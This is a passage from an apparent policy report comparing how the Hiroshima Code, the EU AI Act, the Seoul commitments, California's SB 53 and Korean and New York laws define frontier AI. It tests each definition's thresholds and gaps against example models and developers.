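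A model trained on both scientific papers and genetic sequences is harder to classify. Suppose it can answer questions in English, predict the shape of a protein, suggest experiments and write analysis code. It generates language, and its training compute could easily exceed 10^23 FLOP, in which case it would meet the Commission's indicative criterion. Whether it performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" depends on how one counts them. A biologist would regard these as very different tasks, but a regulator might see them as one subject. None of the Commission's examples of narrow models comes from biology, so they don't resolve the question.

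The Seoul commitments exclude the protein model for the same reason the AI Act does. The Hiroshima Code comes closest to covering it, because the Code's definition has no separate test of generality and its list of risks includes biological weapons. The world's best protein model could reasonably count as one of "the most advanced AI systems", although its developer would be free to disagree.

The EU seems to have excluded narrow models deliberately, since many of the Commission's examples concern them, but it is less clear that it meant to exclude dangerous biological models in particular. In defence of the exclusion, most users of these models are scientists with legitimate aims, and extra paperwork could slow medical research. A protein design is also only one step towards a weapon. Somebody still has to make the protein, and other controls apply at that stage, including the ban in the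 Biological Weapons Convention and the checks many sellers of synthetic DNA run on orders.

However, those safeguards address what people do with a design and don't restrict who can obtain a model that produces it. If the weights of a dangerous specialised model were freely available, the AI Act's rules on systemic risk would give the AI Office no basis for asking the developer what tests it had done. A separate rule for dangerous biological models would deal with this better than stretching "general-purpose" to include them.

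### Developers that stay outside all three

Tern Labs, the invented Toronto company, was almost outside all three instruments before it started selling in Paris. If it had also declined to sign at Seoul, it could have trained one of the best models in the world without being bound by any of them or making a promise under them.

Some large developers, such as ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, may be in this position. The AI Act applies to them only if they have placed a general-purpose model on the EU market, which would have to be checked for each model.

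Weil advises American providers that want to remain outside the AI Act to explicitly exclude use in the EU in their contracts, since a customer's product could otherwise bring the model onto the EU market. Open-weight models are harder to keep off that market, because the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository for download on the EU market as placing it there. A developer could add a licence term against European use, but people in Europe could still download the files and ignore the term.

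The Hiroshima Code comes closest to covering these developers, since the G7 addressed it to organisations anywhere that develop the most advanced AI systems. In practice this achieves little, because a developer is free to ignore the Code, and one based in China probably can't report under it.

The EU deliberately left these developers out. Like most EU product laws, the AI Act covers products on the EU market, and a company that sells an AI model only in Brazil can reasonably expect to answer to Brazilian law. A developer outside all three instruments may still be subject to another country's rules. China, for example, regulates AI services offered to its public.

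But a cyberattack doesn't have to start in the country where the attacker bought access to the model. A criminal could use a model sold only outside Europe to attack a hospital in Madrid, and the Commission would have no power over the model's developer under Chapter V. This limit is also a problem for the Commission official's view of escaped models. If an effect on the EU market is enough to bring an unreleased model under the Act, the same effect should arguably bring in a model sold only in Brazil. A court might reject the official's reading because it could extend the Act to almost any model in the world.

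### The cases compared

The table assumes that the developer has signed the Seoul commitments, except in the last row, and that the model is among the most capable of its kind.

| Case | Hiroshima Code | AI Act, Chapter V | Seoul commitments | Closest text | Is the gap deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model in testing | Covered | Probably not, unless it comes from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market | Covered | Seoul | Yes for research; probably not for escapes |
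| Unreleased model that the developer's EU staff use for their work | Covered | Probably covered if it is a systemic-risk model | Covered | Seoul | Legislators seem to have tried to prevent one |
| Release to a few partners, at least one in the EU | Covered, but perhaps without a transparency report | Probably covered | Covered | AI Act | Little or no gap |
| Release to a few partners, all outside the EU | Covered, but perhaps without a transparency report | Not covered, unless a partner builds it into a product for the EU | Covered | Seoul | A side effect of the territorial rule |
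| Agent built on another company's model | Covered if the agent is advanced enough | Covers the model, but not what the tools add | Covered if the agent matches the most advanced models | Seoul | Partly |
| Specialised biological model | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Hiroshima | Yes for narrow models; unclear for dangerous ones |
| Developer that has joined neither voluntary instrument and avoids the EU | Addressed by the Code, but free to ignore it | Not covered | Not covered | Hiroshima | Yes |

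## Other ways to draw the line

Lawmakers and researchers have used other tests to pick out the AI that needs special rules. Some tests set a higher compute threshold, some compare a model with the leading models, some describe capability without numbers, and some depend on the developer instead of the model.

Applying each approach to two example models shows what it would change. The first is a current flagship from a leading American developer. Its training compute isn't public, so we assume that it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a little more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, and that no other model has taken more. The second is an efficient model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the AI Act's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities, and performs as well as the best model in the world did eight months ago. The Hiroshima Code, the AI Act and the Seoul commitments can all apply to the flagship,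 but the efficient model is a doubtful case under all three.

### A higher fixed threshold

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the AI Act's figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

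California therefore defines "frontier" by a fixed amount of training compute, whereas the Seoul commitments define it by comparison with the most advanced models. Tern Labs, the invented Toronto company, used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that matches the best on the market. That model is frontier AI under the Seoul commitments but not a frontier model in California. On Epoch's estimate, Grok-3 is a frontier model in California, and it will remain one no matter how far newer models surpass it, unless the legislature changes the definition.

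SB 53 also deals more directly than the AI Act with models that never reach the market. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. The largest developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, requiring both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The original bill also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s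 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Law firms disagree about what the amended version requires. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York still has the $100 million condition. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois "materially identical", and California has no such condition. Skadden was probably describing the original version, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the old article. If Latham & Watkins are right, New York has presumably dropped the distillation rule too. That rule could have covered the efficient test model if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model and spent enough.

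South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses the same compute threshold as California but adds two conditions. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold for "high-performance AI" as at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the system must also be state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A model could therefore leave the Korean category once it is no longer state of the art, which can't happen under California's definition.

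Eichen also describes a Korean rule for downstream firms that is broader than the EU's one-third rule. A firm can take on the developer's duties if it expands a high-performance system's use by changing where and how the system operates, even without further training. The rule might therefore cover a firm that adds powerful tools to another firm's flagship system.

All four laws would apply to the flagship if its developer offered it in those places, though Korea's law would also depend on the model's potential effects. None would apply to the efficient model, which would need 20 times as much compute to be covered. The European Commission can add a smaller model to the class it regulates, but SB 53 gives no official that power. In the law's opening findings, the California legislature accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future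 and may then need new legislation.

The higher threshold also affects which countries' companies have to comply. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) selected jurisdictions, including the EU and South Korea, where by published estimates no locally based developer had trained a general-purpose model at the 10^26 level by 30 July 2026. On those estimates, Korea's threshold applied only to foreign developers, and the EU would exempt Mistral AI's models from the presumption if it adopted the same threshold.

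Even the Korean government has had trouble saying which models exceed its compute threshold. In September 2025, seven months after the release of Grok-3, Asia Business Daily reported that officials said no domestic or foreign model met it. The officials may have counted only models whose developers had confirmed their compute figures. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects to the threshold itself as blunt and calls for oversight based on how AI performs.

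### A line that moves with the leaders

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many more models a fixed threshold will cover each year as developers buy more computing power.

Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power that will go into AI. They averaged two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the lower one three times the weight, and got about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra. The simulation added models to each size band until it had used up the band's compute. They ran it 1,000 times, varying the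 growth rate, the split between sizes and the largest model's share of the total.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The middle columns are running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
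| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their intervals. The check offers limited support because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. They expect their medians to be too low because their data come from a list of notable models, which misses some smaller ones. On the other hand, the forecast counts models worldwide, including those that nobody offers in the EU or the United States.

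The early evidence for the higher threshold is mixed. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, on the law Illinois enacted in 2026, reports that only "a handful" of models exceed 10^26, with about 30 projected by 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24. They may have overestimated, or some developers may have passed the threshold without publishing how much compute they used.

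The last column hardly changes, which is the main attraction of a threshold tied to the largest training run. A rough calculation shows why. Let T be all the training compute used in a year, s the largest model's share of it, and a the average size of the models within a factor of ten of the largest, as a fraction of the largest. If those models use 90% of the compute, their number is:

N = 0.9 × T / (a × s × T) = 0.9 / (a × s)

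T cancels out, so the number of models covered doesn't grow with the industry's computing power. If the largest model takes 16% of the compute and the average model in the group is 39% of its size, both roughly the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumptions, N is about 14. If more companies train models of nearly the largest size, s falls and the rule covers more models.

In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would look up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. Extra duties would apply to any model trained in the next three months that was at least a tenth as large. If the flagship were the largest model, the line would be at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The flagship would be above the line, but the efficient model, with a hundredth of the flagship's compute, would be below it by a wider margin than under the AI Act.

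Another way to compare a model with the leaders is by how far its performance lags behind theirs in time, rather than by compute. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly treats a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

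This settles how far behind the leader a frontier model can be, which the Seoul signatories left open. The discussion of the Seoul definition used three invented models: Alder, which scored 62 in January, Birch, which scored 75 in May, and Cedar, which scored 72 in September. All three are still frontier models at the end of the year, because no better model is yet a year old. Alder and Cedar drop out the following May, when Birch reaches 12 months. If a fourth model scores 95 in January, Birch remains a frontier model until the January after that.

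The efficient test model qualifies under both versions because it is only eight months behind. It would stop qualifying about four months later unless progress slowed. That might be too short for duties such as monitoring incidents, so a law using this rule would do better to fix a model's status at release.

The two versions can give different results for models with few users. Claude Mythos Preview went only to vetted partners, so under the Forum's rule it would arguably never count as "widely deployed" or displace an older model. Under Brundage and colleagues' wording, it could define the state of the art from its first day.

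### Capability without numbers

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability in general or specialised fields, along with the agents, groups of agents and robots built on them. It uses no thresholds. Contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as researchers in Europe. The definition only sets the scope of a study, so it imposes no legal duties.

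The report's definition covers several cases that the three instruments handle badly. A leading protein-design model would qualify because it is at the frontier of a specialised field. An agent that gets much of its ability from tools could also qualify, because the report says the boundary depends on tools, permissions and operating environments as well as on the model. But the definition isn't entirely consistent. The report also says that frontier AI typically has a foundation model at its core, with strong abilities across a broad range of tasks, which doesn't describe most protein-design models.

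The flagship clearly qualifies. The efficient model might too, if "at the frontier" includes models that are eight months behind, but the report doesn't specify how far behind a model can be and still qualify.

Most governments outside the United States and China also rely on descriptions. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance and strategies in 20 jurisdictions and found that 17 define general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI. Fifteen of the 17 identify the models by a written description, the type of content they produce, or both. Only the EU and Korea add a numerical threshold and a power of designation.

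To compare the wording, Schwab and colleagues divided the idea of general-purpose AI into six dimensions:

- large scale, in parameters or training compute
- ability to perform a variety of tasks
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
- use as a foundation for other AI systems
- being advanced, or performing well compared with other AI
- potential for high impact because of market reach and risk

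Only the EU's definitions, taken together, cover all six dimensions. Australia's cover five, and those of Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan cover none, because they define generative AI by what it produces. The researchers acknowledge that they built their framework partly from the AI Act, so the EU's full score is unsurprising. By the same measure, the Seoul definition covers two dimensions, variety of tasks and being advanced. The Hiroshima Code's phrase clearly covers only the second, although its reference to foundation models suggests that the drafters were also thinking of other systems built on a model.

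The study also found that governments define general-purpose AI or similar terms less often in binding instruments, where definitions matter most, than in non-binding ones. Of the 20 binding instruments in the sample, 15 impose duties without such a definition, while nearly half of the non-binding documents include one.

### A test of the developer

SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents. They don't have to publish a safety framework or send assessments of internal use to the state.

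Illinois uses the same revenue figure in SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, even if it trained the same model as a larger rival.

Laws can also measure a company by its spending on compute or its number of users. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute across all their frontier models. Korea uses several measures to decide which foreign companies need a local representative, including total revenue, revenue from AI services, and whether they have a million daily users in the country.

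All these laws except Korea's rule on representatives combine the company test with a compute threshold, so the American laws don't cover the efficient model, whoever makes it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that regulation should mainly target the company itself, with a trigger such as its spending on AI research and development. Such a rule would cover a large company's efficient model along with its flagship, but not the same efficient model from a small start-up.

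Many safety measures belong to a company rather than to any one model, which is a reason to draw the line by company even if that seems arbitrary when two models are equally dangerous. A developer has one security team and one set of staff who can stop a release. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, with more demanding audits for the companies closest to the state of the art. A company test also avoids some of the hardest questions under the AI Act, such as whether a shelved model came from the same pre-training run as one on the market.

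### Comparing the tests

| Test | Certainty before training | Durability | Cost of measurement | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 10^26 FLOP | High | Low | Low for the developer | Stop just below the line, or distil from a larger model |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Fairly high | Medium | Low for the developer; the regulator must find the largest run | The same methods |
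| No more than a year behind in performance | Medium | High | Moderate, with repeated tests | Choose favourable benchmarks |
| Description of capability | Low | High | High if a regulator checks | Judge its own model generously |
| Company revenue | High | Fairly high | Very low | Rely on investors instead of sales |

The moving compute threshold offers more certainty than it might seem, because it is tied to the largest training run to date and so can only rise. A developer that plans to stay below today's threshold will still be below it when training ends. The uncertainty is mainly for developers slightly above the threshold, who may no longer have the extra duties if it rises. The regulator has a harder job, because the threshold depends on a single compute figure and leading developers often keep these figures secret.

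Company revenue is the easiest measure to apply, since large firms already have audited accounts. A company couldn't avoid a revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries, because the American laws include the revenue of affiliates under common control. But a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, even if it is training the most capable model. Spending on compute would be a better test for such a company.

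Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs, is the most serious way around both compute thresholds. SB 53 doesn't mention the compute used for the larger model. New York's original rule dealt with distillation directly, but this required a longer definition.

Only the time lag clearly includes the efficient model and sets a limit that an outsider could check. It would be a useful addition to the AI Act, as a reason for the Commission to examine a model for designation. A company test makes more sense for duties such as protecting weights, reporting incidents and controlling internal use, because a developer can't sensibly secure its flagship model and leave the rest of its network open.

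By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can know it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

### The case against a common definition

California, New York and Illinois have shown that governments can agree on one definition, at least when they want similar things. A developer can do one calculation for all three states. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must also follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose.

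The three international instruments need different things from a definition. Reporting under the Hiroshima Code benefits from a wide scope, the AI Act needs a test that firms can apply themselves, and the Seoul promise to halt development would make little sense for a translation app. A common definition narrow enough for the Seoul commitments would exclude most of the organisations that have filed Hiroshima reports. If the definition were broad enough for the Hiroshima Code, the Seoul promises would become far too strict or meaningless.

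*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. It recommends that policymakers decide what they want to achieve and then choose a threshold to match, which may mean changing the metric as well as the number. The report also shows how much the meaning of "frontier model" depends on the purpose of the definition. It lists DeepSeek's R1 as a frontier model, although R1 probably took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train. SB 53, which cites the report, excludes such a model because the legislature was setting duties rather than describing the field.

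Even a single law may need different scopes for different requirements. Publishing a few facts about a model costs little, so a legislature can require it of many developers. An annual audit is expensive, so Illinois requires one only from companies with large revenues. The AI Act makes a similar distinction between ordinary general-purpose models and those with systemic risk.

If every government used the same definition, they would also all make the same mistakes. With a shared threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for example, no law would single out the efficient model. If governments use different tests, one may notice a model that the others have missed.

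Governments could set their own thresholds but agree on how to measure models. This would answer much of the objection to separate definitions, which is that they take up developers' time and let developers describe the same model differently to different authorities. For example, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. A developer could therefore correctly report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to the Commission and 9 × 10^25 to California for the same model. If governments shared a method of counting and a rule on when two versions are the same model, they could compare their figures even with different thresholds.
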